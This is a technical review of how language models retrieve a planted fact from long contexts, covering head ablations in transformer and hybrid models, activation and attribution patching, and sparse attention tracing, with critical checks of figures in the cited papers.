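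Over 4,096 tokens, the 32 slowest dimensions in OLMo-2 turn by less than 13 degrees, so they carry very little information about where a token is in the prompt. They are better suited to matching content at any distance, although Bayram takes the results to mean that slow dimensions encode long-range position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) supports the content-matching interpretation and describes the slowest pairs as semantic channels. In the apostrophe head of Gemma 7B, one slow pair directs attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is the head's attention sink. The pair adds about 25 to the match score between an ordinary token and that marker, and subtracts about 85 from the score with any other token.

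In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 heads completely left accuracy at 0.58, but zeroing an eighth of the dimensions in only 30 heads left it at 0.31. The two experiments used different prompt lengths, so the comparison is rough. The larger drop may occur because a head without its slow dimensions still adds its output to the residual stream, and that output may be wrong if the head no longer attends to the right content or to the attention sink. Partial removal can then do more harm than full removal, so the drop in recall doesn't measure only what the slow dimensions contribute.

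### Removing attention from hybrid models

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled all the attention layers in three hybrid models, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, to see whether the recurrent layers could retrieve anything on their own. They used Kamradt's sandwich needle in prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question, which helps purely recurrent models, didn't help these.

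Michalak and Abreu also kept only the heads with the lowest entropy in each attention layer, which concentrate their attention on few tokens, and zeroed the rest. Jamba has 32 heads in each of its four attention layers. It scored 100% with 27 or more heads per layer. With fewer heads, its score declined slowly until about six were left, then dropped sharply. They describe retrieval with five heads per layer, about 15% of the total, as near-perfect.

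The heads that make up the 15% are chosen while the model runs, so they can differ from token to token. The result therefore doesn't identify a fixed set of 20 heads that is enough, and Lin and colleagues' findings suggest that a fixed set might do worse. Wu and colleagues used a fixed list on an earlier Jamba model and found that masking its top retrieval heads hurt the needle test much more than masking random heads.

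RecurrentGemma-2B is a weaker test case because the intact model scored only 50.3%. Hiding the needle from its attention during generation reduced this to 3.7%, while hiding everything except the needle raised it to 85.7%. Attention to much of the other text therefore seems to interfere with retrieval.

Removing attention also damaged other abilities. Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU without attention, compared with six when it kept five heads per layer. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, the loss without attention was only 6.6 points. Bick and colleagues' experiment with Zamba2 suggested that choosing an answer letter on MMLU can depend on retrieval.

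Michalak and Abreu's experiment supports the claim that recurrent layers can't retrieve without attention. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. Testing that would require removing the recurrent layers instead, to see whether attention can retrieve without them.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tests this by removing layers from Qwen3.5-9B, which has three recurrent layers before each attention layer. The task was to look up one word in a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood". Removing the first three recurrent layers, with all the attention layers left intact, cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01. But perplexity also rose from 10.6 to 1,059, which left the model hardly usable for anything, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that those layers retrieve. Replacing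 them with a fixed linear map that processes each token separately restored accuracy to 1.00. For this task, then, the three layers encode which token is which and don't need to carry information between positions.

A later block of recurrent layers determines what to look for, and the attention layer right after it, layer 19, retrieves it. Layer 19 is where the answer first becomes available. Zeng and colleagues replaced the block's output at the last position with its output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then gave the answer to that other question in 99% of cases, although the question in its own prompt had not changed.

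Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, compared the two routes more evenly. They let only one kind of layer, attention or recurrent, carry information from a text to the question about it, while both kinds kept working within each. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the questions correctly when intact, 20.2% when only attention could carry information across, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Attention carries most of the information, but the model loses a third of its correct answers without the recurrent route. The losses were larger for questions whose answer doesn't appear word for word in the text, so a plain needle test probably understates how much the recurrent layers contribute.

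### Backup heads

Zeng and colleagues also removed the block before layer 19. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, but the share of attention that layer 19 gave to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the correct answer's logit lead fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Accuracy alone doesn't show the block's role in retrieval because attention layers 23 and 27 made up for its loss. Smaller hybrids were less able to compensate. Removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B.

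*The Hydra Effect* (2023), which gave this kind of compensation its name, found that when one attention layer is removed, another changes its output to make up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and might have taught it to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but the repair was incomplete and left a small, noticeable change in the logits.

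Because heads can back each other up, the effect of ablating several together isn't the sum of their separate effects. If either of two heads can deliver 12345 alone, retrieval fails only when both are removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found a similar pattern for induction. Disabling the five strongest induction heads didn't abolish induction in any model, and in GPT-2 large it removed only 3.6% of the ability. Wu and colleagues likewise say that retrieval heads compensate for one another, which is why a model with some of them masked can still recite part of the needle.

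### Needed, sufficient and complete

A set of heads is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model succeeds with only those heads working. Bayram calls the 87 heads in OLMo-2 necessary, and elsewhere in the paper says that the same ablation shows they are sufficient. It does not show this, because a test of sufficiency would have to disable the other 937 heads and keep the 87.

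Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) came close to such an experiment in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They zeroed each head of Llama-3.2-1B in turn, ranked the heads by how much this lowered accuracy on a key-value lookup task, and kept the top 10 of 512. They replaced the others with recurrent components and trained the new model to imitate the original.

| Attention heads kept | Key-value lookup | SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) |
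|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| 512 (original model) | 99.3% | 78.6% |

With 10 attention heads, the retrained model kept 95% of the original's average score on five tasks that rely on retrieval. The original Llama might still need more than those 10, because the new components may have taken over part of the retrieval during retraining.

A set of components that is both necessary and sufficient for retrieval may still not be the complete mechanism. A complete account would also include the parts that encode the tokens, form the query and turn the copied information into an answer, as well as what each part passes to the next. In Qwen3.5-9B, an experimenter who looked only for attention heads would miss the recurrent block that determines which entry those heads read.

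Bick and colleagues ranked heads by removing them one at a time, which also puts any head with a good backup near the bottom. If two heads can replace each other, removing either one has little effect, so the procedure may discard both. The retrained model's high scores mean either that Llama has few such pairs or that the new components learned the discarded heads' function.

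## Swapping hidden states to find the layers and tokens that carry the fact

Disabling a head can show that the model needs it, but not what the head was carrying or where the number was at that stage. Activation patching is more specific. The experimenter copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the second run then gives the first prompt's answer, the copied state contained whatever made the two answers differ.

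Take two prompts that are identical except that one contains 12345 and the other 54321. Call the run that supplies the state the source run (here the one with 12345) and the run that receives it the target run. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the source run's residual stream after every layer.
2. Run the target prompt again, but after a chosen layer, replace the vector at a chosen position with the saved vector from the same layer and position.
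3. Let the later layers process the new vector as usual, and measure how far the answer moves from 54321 towards 12345.

The measure is $\Delta$, the logit of "123" minus the logit of "543". Dividing the change in $\Delta$ by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives the normalised effect:

$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

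If $\Delta$ is −8 in the target run, 8 in the source run and 4 after the patch, then $E$ is 12/16, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change $\Delta$, and 1 means the patched target run favours 12345 as strongly as the source run did. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, $E$ can fall outside this range, because a patch can move $\Delta$ past its source-run value or in the opposite direction.

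A residual vector contains everything earlier layers have written at its position, so patching it tests what the position holds by that layer. To test a single head, the experimenter copies only that head's output.

### How the effect should move from the needle to the answer

Some of the results are certain in advance:

| Copied vectors | Effect before the first layer | Effect after the last layer |
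|---|---|---|
| Both tokens of the number | 1 | 0 |
| Last position of the prompt | 0 | 1 |

Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the number's tokens, so copying those vectors turns the target run into the source run. After the last layer, the scores for the first answer token depend only on the vector at the last position. These four values therefore help check the code but provide no information about the model.

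In between, the effect must move from the needle to the answer position, and the layers where it moves show when attention transferred the number. Suppose the effect at the number's tokens drops from 0.9 after layer 14 to 0.1 after layer 18. A patch after layer 18 comes too late to affect the heads in layers 15 to 18, so those heads must have done most of the reading. If the effect at the answer position rises over the same layers, the number probably went there directly. If it doesn't rise until layer 24, some other token probably held the number in the meantime, and patching the tokens after the needle should help find it.

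The layer where the two curves cross doesn't show when the model found the needle, because these two prompts differ only in the number. Studying how the model finds the needle requires prompts that ask different questions.

### Separating the request from the answer

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) changed both the text and the question. They built ORION, a collection of 15 retrieval tasks in six areas, including question answering, translation and code. Every prompt combines a context with a request, and within a task, any request can go with any context. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and copied only the vector at the last position.

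For example, the source prompt might tell a story about Alice in London and ask for the city, while the target prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. The patched model then has three plausible answers, each of which indicates what the copied vector contained. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the answer depended on the layer as follows:

| Where the patch went in | Answer | What the last position held |
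|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | Nothing yet that affects the answer |
| Layers 15 and 16 | Paris | The request for a city, but no particular city |
| After layer 27 | London | The answer itself |

(The paper's written definitions of the first and last boundary have their labels swapped. The order here follows its results.)

The middle row is the most informative because neither unpatched run gives the answer "Paris", so the model must have combined the source prompt's request with the target prompt's story. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. They conclude that the middle layers at the last position process the request and the late layers retrieve the answer from the context. The model probably forms the request earlier, at the question's tokens, and attention then moves it to the last position around layer 15.

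Request-patching worked in 98 of 106 model-task pairs, all with tasks the model could already solve more than 70% of the time. Variengien and Winsor counted it as working if the combined answer got at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The count uses the best layer for each pair, so it doesn't show that the same layer works for all of them. Most failures occurred with large models on a simple task of continuing a repeated pattern.

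The swap also worked when one prompt had the question before the story and the other had it after, so the copied vector reflects the question's meaning more than its wording or position. The best layer for the swap was similar across most tasks. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, it was between 39 and 43 for every task. Zeng and colleagues did the same kind of experiment in Qwen3.5-9B, a newer hybrid model, which answered another prompt's question 99% of the time after the swap.

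Retrieval happens at similar layers from one prompt to the next, but different heads can do it. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor found heads that retrieved the city only when it had a particular name. One head in layer 22 contributed when the answer was Cusco and did little for other cities. A list of retrieval heads from one set of needles may therefore miss heads that matter for other values.

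Variengien and Winsor also used request-patching to counter distractors. They added text that led Pythia-12B to name the wrong city, which cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Copying in the last-position vector from a single prompt without a distractor raised accuracy to 97.5%. The distractor must have worked mainly by changing the request in this case, because the patch left the distracting text in the context, where later layers could still read it.

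ORION's contexts are short stories, lists of letter pairs and snippets of code. The prompts had to fit in 1,024 tokens because the 18 models include GPT-2, whose window is that size. Finding a city in a short story involves far less competition for attention than finding a needle among 100,000 tokens, and the results don't show whether the same layers would retrieve the needle.

### Counting needles in 10,000 tokens

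In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) patched much longer prompts. They scattered records through about 10,000 tokens of text and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many there were. The models first had to answer directly after the word "Total:".

Shan and colleagues made the altered prompt by replacing the records with ordinary text of the same length. They copied the vectors at the records' positions from the original run into the altered run, one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced the error in the count. They also copied vectors in the other direction and measured how much the error grew. The effect was 47–50% at layer 1 and fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma.

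These percentages are changes in the error as a share of the true count, not values of the normalised effect $E$. If replacing the records raised the error from 10% to 60% of the true count, a patch that undid all the damage would score 50%. So the figure at layer 1 doesn't mean that half the information was missing.

Shan and colleagues next looked for heads that collect the records. They scored each head at the last position by how much attention it gave to the records and how evenly it spread that attention. The top heads were mostly in layers 22 to 29 of Qwen and 30 to 36 of Gemma. Disabling 32 of them in Qwen changed the count by 54.5% of its true value, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. Disabling six in Gemma changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

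Shan and colleagues describe three stages. Early layers form a representation of each record, heads in the middle layers collect the records, and the last position consolidates them into a number. This fits Qwen fairly well, because restoring the records stops helping at around the layers where the collecting heads begin. (These heads are in layers 22 to 29 of 36, so "middle" is a loose description.) It fits Gemma less well. If heads in layers 30 to 36 collect information from the records, restoring the records after layer 18 should still help, but it hardly does.

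A late patch may fail for at least two reasons. Earlier layers may have set up the last position to attend to records, and a late patch doesn't restore that setup. Or the late heads may never read the patched vectors. Some small Gemma models reuse keys and values from earlier layers in their later ones. If this model does too, a patch to the residual stream in those later layers comes after the model has stored the keys and values that the late heads read.

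For the last stage, Shan and colleagues copied the vector at the last position between prompts with different counts. At the final layer, the model's answer matched the source prompt in 95.8% of cases in Qwen and 100% in Gemma. Patching at that layer was almost guaranteed to give a result close to 100%, so the result confirms that the patch works but doesn't show where the model forms the count.

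The study also illustrates why patching is useful even when a simpler analysis can already read the information. A linear model could use the vector at the end of each record to predict how many records had appeared so far, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. But when Shan and colleagues shifted the vector at the last record along the direction that the linear model had found, the count didn't reliably go up or down as intended. The language model evidently didn't use the information in the form that the linear model had found.

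### Tokens that hold the fact on the way

The counting study patched only the records and the last position, but the fact may also pass through other tokens. In an example from Bick and colleagues, the context includes the dictionary line "scallops:50". A gather head stores the key and value together in the hidden state of the newline that ends the line, and an aggregate head later reads that newline from the last position.

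The newline now holds both the key and the value in one vector, so the aggregate head doesn't have to locate the key before reading the value. Once the gather head has run, patching "50" has no effect on this route. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gather head is in layer 16 and the aggregate head is in layer 17. Between those layers, the value on this route is at the newline, so patching only "50" and the last position would miss it.

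Removing either head makes the model worse at this task. Bick and colleagues tested 55 dictionary sizes and found that the aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew.

The dependence between the two heads is clearer in a pruned version of the model. Bick and colleagues removed all the layers after layer 17 and kept only these two heads in the last two remaining layers. The pruned model still scored 66% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where it has to match an answer to its letter. Removing either head reduced the MMLU score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but left the score on tests of knowledge at 39%.

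They then restricted the gather head to attending within one answer option, and the aggregate head to attending to the last token of each option. MMLU accuracy didn't fall. This is stronger evidence for the route than the removals, because the aggregate head could access the options only through those last tokens.

Text that the model has written itself can also carry the information needed for the answer. When Shan and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the models listed the records one by one and then gave a total. Once the list was complete, the answer came from the list and no longer from the haystack. Erasing the models' representations of the original records left accuracy at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while erasing their representations of the list cut it to 1% and 15%.

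The hidden states in the list also encode the model's progress. Shan and colleagues copied the state at the end of one list item to the end of the item before it. If the model used that state to choose the next record, it should skip one. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with none and two when they copied in the item's own state. After nearly all of these skips, the model continued from its new place in the list without another patch. The copied states contained the record's content as well as the count, so the experiment doesn't show which the model relied on.

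### Three ways to pick the right item

When a text contains many key-value pairs, the model must identify which value belongs to the key in the question. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three mechanisms for doing this. A positional mechanism finds the relevant pair's position in the list, such as second, and retrieves the value there. A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the key from the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer, computed in an earlier step, to the answer token itself.

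All three give the same answer in an ordinary prompt. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts like these:

- **Target:** Ann loves ale. Joe loves jam. Pete loves pie. Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Source:** Joe loves ale. Ann loves pie. Pete loves jam. Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the vector at the last position just before the layer where retrieval begins. Without a patch, the answer to the target prompt is "tea". With the patch, each mechanism gives a different answer:

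| Mechanism | What it takes from the source run | Answer in the target run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The experiment covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. There it often led to a neighbour of the right group, and the other two mechanisms became more important.

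The lexical mechanism mostly took over when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one when it came first. The causal mask explains this difference. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim, so a search for Tim can find it. The vector at "Tim" can't contain information about tea, so the model can't find "Tim" directly by searching for tea and first has to obtain a pointer to it. In the magic-number needle, the key comes before the value, so a lexical search can find the number.

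The reflexive mechanism is hard to tell apart from copying the answer, since the output is "pie" either way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that didn't occur in the target prompt. If the copied vector had already contained the answer, the model would have output "cod". It didn't when they patched the usual layer, so the vector there held only a pointer to the answer. Patching the next layer did produce "cod", which means the vector held the word itself by then.

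Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts a score $Y_i$ for the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_R\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. Each of the other two terms adds weight to a single group, and the amount also depends on that group's place in the list. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account scored 0.44, worse than the roughly 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

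They then added filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. As the text grew, Gemma-2-2B relied less on the lexical mechanism and more on the positional one, which also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable information about position for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. However, the evidence on length comes from one small model, and the filler contained no distractors.

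The three mechanisms also make the results from ORION harder to interpret. If the city came first in both stories, a vector that meant "the first item" would lead to "Paris" just as well as one that meant "the city". Request-patching alone can't distinguish the two unless the order varies between the contexts.

### What depends on the prompts and the measure

Patching can detect only what differs between the two runs, so a claim such as "layer 16 carries the needle" is incomplete without a description of the prompts. Replacing the needle with ordinary text, as in the counting study, changes everything about the needle at once, including whether the prompt contains one.

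The choice of measure also affects the results. In Pythia-2.8B, the accuracy of request-patching jumps from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Accuracy depends only on which token has the highest score, so it could jump like this even if the request builds up over several layers and overtakes its competitor at layer 15. Variengien and Winsor also place the outer boundaries where the probability of an answer passes 80% of its normal level, a threshold they call arbitrary.

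The normalised effect is unreliable when the model barely distinguishes between the two answers, because the denominator is then close to zero and a tiny change can produce a huge effect. Dropping these prompt pairs avoids the problem but also removes the hardest prompts.

### States the model would never reach by itself

After a patch, the later layers process a combination of states that may never occur in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the states from ordinary runs lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, with one at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Replacing the second coordinate of the first state with that of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre.

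Copying a whole vector avoids this problem because the vector occurred in a real run, but the combination of vectors across positions can still be unnatural. In request-patching, the vector at the last position comes from a question about a city, while the question in the prompt is about a name. To check whether this mattered, Variengien and Winsor compared the patched run with an ordinary prompt containing the same story and the patched-in question. The late components of Pythia-2.8B behaved similarly in both cases, with differences of less than 12%.

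Grant and colleagues call a patched state's departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A pernicious patch can produce the expected answer and so seem to confirm a mechanism that the model never uses.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how well researchers could detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when a patch produced an unusual state. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. The tasks were choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she".

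Measuring how far the patched state was from natural ones didn't reliably identify misleading patching successes. On the pronoun task, successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than other successes. Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified most of the misleading successes but was much less reliable when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range.

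The risk was greatest for methods that search for the best direction to patch, because they can find and use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained such a method with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on unusual activity in individual neurons, but in a restricted search on the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the verb task did. Plain copying of whole vectors seems fairly safe by comparison, although these tests used single sentences and could have missed pathways whose activity stays within the normal range.

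Patching a neighbouring position as a control takes less work. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patches at two adjacent tokens in Gemma 3 disturbed the states by the same small amount, but one restored 24.3% of the original stated confidence and the other −1.4%. General disruption can't explain this difference. The equivalent in a needle test would be to patch a haystack token next to the number.

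### Effects that change when another part changes

Most studies patch one place at a time and then combine the results into an account of the whole mechanism. This assumes that a head's effect stays the same when other heads change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally can't test this assumption.

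They propose a test with four runs. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when head A has output $u$ and head B has output $v$, and let 0 stand for a head's original output. Then

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero if the two effects simply add up. Suppose either of two heads can supply 12345 to a later MLP block, and the replacement outputs come from a prompt without a needle. The logit difference is 8 in the original run, 8 with either head replaced and 0 with both replaced. Patching one head at a time gives no effect for either, so both look irrelevant. The four runs give $T = 0 - 8 - 8 + 8 = -8$, which reveals that each can stand in for the other.

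To measure $Y(u,0)$, the experimenter has to hold head B at its original output while changing head A. An ordinary patch to A also lets B's output change, so it doesn't measure $Y(u,0)$.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to two types of head that help GPT-2 small choose the right name in a sentence. The heads' effects were nearly additive. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. A repeat with 24 new prompts also found small deviations, but the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

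The test held the later head's output fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where one head changes what another reads. This happens between gather and aggregate heads, and between backup heads and the heads they replace. Near-additivity in this one circuit is therefore little reason to expect it in retrieval.

### Cost and gradient estimates

A complete patching map needs one run for every layer and position. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that is 360,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. Patching only the needle, as one unit, and the last position reduces this to 72 runs, but misses any token in between, including the newline that carries "scallops:50". One way to look for such tokens is to map attention routes using sparse attention.

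The late part of the fact's route takes much less compute to study than the early part. No earlier position depends on the last one, so after a patch there the model can reuse its stored keys and values and recompute only that position. A patch to a needle at depth 0.1 can affect the remaining 90% of the prompt, so all of those positions have to be recomputed.

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the state in the target run, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the change that the patch would make and $M$ the measured output, the true and estimated effects are

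$$M(\mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) - M(\mathbf{a}) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} M \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every hidden state. Using these gradients to estimate the effect of a swap assumes that the output changes linearly with the state, which softmax, normalisation and MLP blocks can all violate. The backward pass also requires keeping the intermediate results for the whole prompt in memory, so the method saves more time than memory.

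In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with the effects of real patches. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their correction adds a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H\boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $H$ describes how the gradient changes. It can be applied once or in several smaller steps.

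| Model and task | Gradient estimate | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The correction works well when a model chooses a name from the prompt, the task here most like retrieving a needle. It hardly helps when the model recalls a fact, and in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error. Errors of this size can make an important head look minor. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate.

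Zhang and Wang recommend screening all the components with the gradient, then correcting only those whose second-order term is large compared with the estimate. On GPT-2's name task, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. For a needle test, it would make sense to finish by running real patches on the shortlist and on a few components that the gradient ranked low.

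## Mapping attention routes in long contexts with sparse attention

An attention pattern records how strongly each position attends to every earlier one, so it should help find the intermediate tokens that carry the number from the needle to the answer, but its size makes this difficult. Over 100,000 tokens, one head's pattern is a 100,000 by 100,000 table of weights, which takes up 20 GB at two bytes per weight.

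*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.84 TB as the storage needed for every attention pattern in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers of eight heads. But at 20 GB per head, the total is 5.44 TB; 3.84 TB would be correct for 24 layers. The causal mask leaves half of each pattern empty, so storing only the other half would take 2.72 TB.

Gemma 3 itself needs less than this because most of its layers don't use full attention. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it has five local layers for every global one, and a position in a local layer can attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports five global layers in the 4B model. The 40 full patterns in those layers take 800 GB, while the 232 local patterns take less than 50 GB in total.

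Computing the retrieval score takes only 200 KB per head for each answer token, but the score misses any attention that occurs before the answer begins, such as that of Llama's gather head. Finding a route through other tokens requires searching the rest of the attention pattern without storing all of it.

### How STREAM finds the strongest links

Rosser and colleagues call their general approach sparse tracing and their algorithm STREAM. It adapts HiP attention, a method for running models faster on long texts. For each head, it works as follows:

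1. Cut the queries and the keys into blocks of, say, 32 tokens.
2. For each query block, divide the keys into $k$ equal stretches and cut each stretch in half.
3. Score the halves, keep the best $k$, and halve those again until each is a single block.
4. Run the model with every query block restricted to its $k$ chosen key blocks, and check whether it still produces two correct tokens in a row.
5. Use binary search to find the smallest $k$ that passes.

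The search is fast because it scores only one sample block from each half, the first that the causal mask allows. The score is the largest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in the sample block. With 3,125 key blocks (100,000 tokens) and $k = 10$, the search computes about 180 scores per query block instead of 3,125.

The shortcut can miss the needle. Suppose there are 16 key blocks, numbered 0 to 15, the needle is in block 10, and $k$ is 2. The first round compares blocks 0, 4, 8 and 12. If blocks 0 and 12 score highest, the search discards blocks 8 to 11 without scoring block 10. Sampling works best when neighbouring blocks have similar scores, but a needle is by design unlike the text around it.

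At $k = 10$, the finished mask for a text of 100,000 tokens is a list of only 31,250 block numbers per head. Memory grows linearly with the length of the text if $k$ stays the same, but quadratically if the model needs a fixed percentage of the links.

Rosser and colleagues leave the first three layers unpruned because attention there is denser and pruning it degrades the model severely. STREAM therefore can't trace information that moves between tokens in those layers. In Gemma 3, all three use local attention, so STREAM still covers every global layer.

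Requiring two correct tokens is a lenient test for numbers. Google DeepMind's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so if the needle is 12345, a model that answers "12" and then gets the rest wrong would pass. Rosser and colleagues report that once a model gets two tokens right, it typically produces the full answer at any higher $k$. Requiring the whole number would still be safer, since a guess gets two random digits right 1% of the time.

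### Needles in up to 20,000 tokens

Rosser and colleagues tested STREAM on RULER's needle task with Gemma 3 1B, using contexts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. STREAM pruned 90–96% of the attention links while the model still retrieved two tokens of the needle, and the needle remained visible in the pruned attention maps.

The remaining attention is less sparse than the percentages make it seem. With blocks of 32 tokens, a 20,000-token text has 195,625 pairs of blocks that the causal mask allows. Keeping 4% of them leaves each query block in each head with about 12 key blocks on average, or about 400 tokens.

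The published maps also show only one head per text, the one with the most peaked attention. A head chosen this way is likely to have a clear pattern whether or not it matters for the answer. In a separate experiment on long reasoning traces, STREAM pruned 97–99% of the links, but which heads had the most peaked attention varied with the length of the text. Rosser and colleagues say this needs more research.

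They also varied the needle's depth and found that pruning did the most damage to needles near the end of long texts. They attribute this to the fixed $k$, because a query block near the end has more candidate key blocks than an early one and so loses a larger share of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answer is at the end of the prompt wherever the needle is, and its query block always has the same number of candidates. Pruning might affect late needles more because the positions just after them, which could help pass their information on, are also heavily pruned.

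An inconsistency in the paper makes this experiment hard to interpret. Rosser and colleagues set $k$ through a parameter $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$k = \left\lfloor 1 + \left(\frac{T}{b_q} - 1\right)s \right\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $b_q$ the size of a query block. They write that a larger $s$ means more pruning, but in the formula a larger $s$ gives a larger $k$, which keeps more blocks. They report failures above 8,000 tokens when $s$ is at least 0.1. With blocks of 32 tokens, a text of 8,000 tokens has 250 blocks. At $s = 0.1$ the formula keeps 25 of them for each query block. If the written description is right and the formula should contain $1 - s$, it keeps 225. Failing with 225 of 250 blocks would be a very different result from failing with 25.

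### A route map for one needle

To trace the needle's route, Rosser and colleagues used a 1,000-token prompt with the needle near the middle and blocks of 32 tokens. Gemma 3 1B found the needle at $k = 6$ and failed at $k = 3$. They subtracted the $k = 3$ masks from the $k = 6$ masks in every head and drew the remaining links as a graph. They interpreted the graph as showing that information from the needle reached the output along two routes, one through blocks 18 and 19 and the other through the last few blocks of the prompt.

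This map is coarse. The prompt has 32 blocks, including a partly filled last one. The first query block can attend to one key block, the second to two, and so on, which makes 528 pairs. At $k = 6$, the first six query blocks keep all 21 of their pairs and the other 26 keep six each, for a total of 177. The mask therefore prunes only 66% of the pairs. Counting the future positions that the causal mask already excludes raises the figure to 83%, still well below 90–96%.

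At $k = 3$, the same calculation gives 93 pairs, so the subtraction leaves at least 84 links per head. The model has 26 layers with four heads each, and 23 of the layers are pruned, so at least 7,728 links differ between success and failure. If the model also fails at $k = 5$, subtracting the $k = 5$ masks instead could reduce the number to 27 per head, or 2,484 in total.

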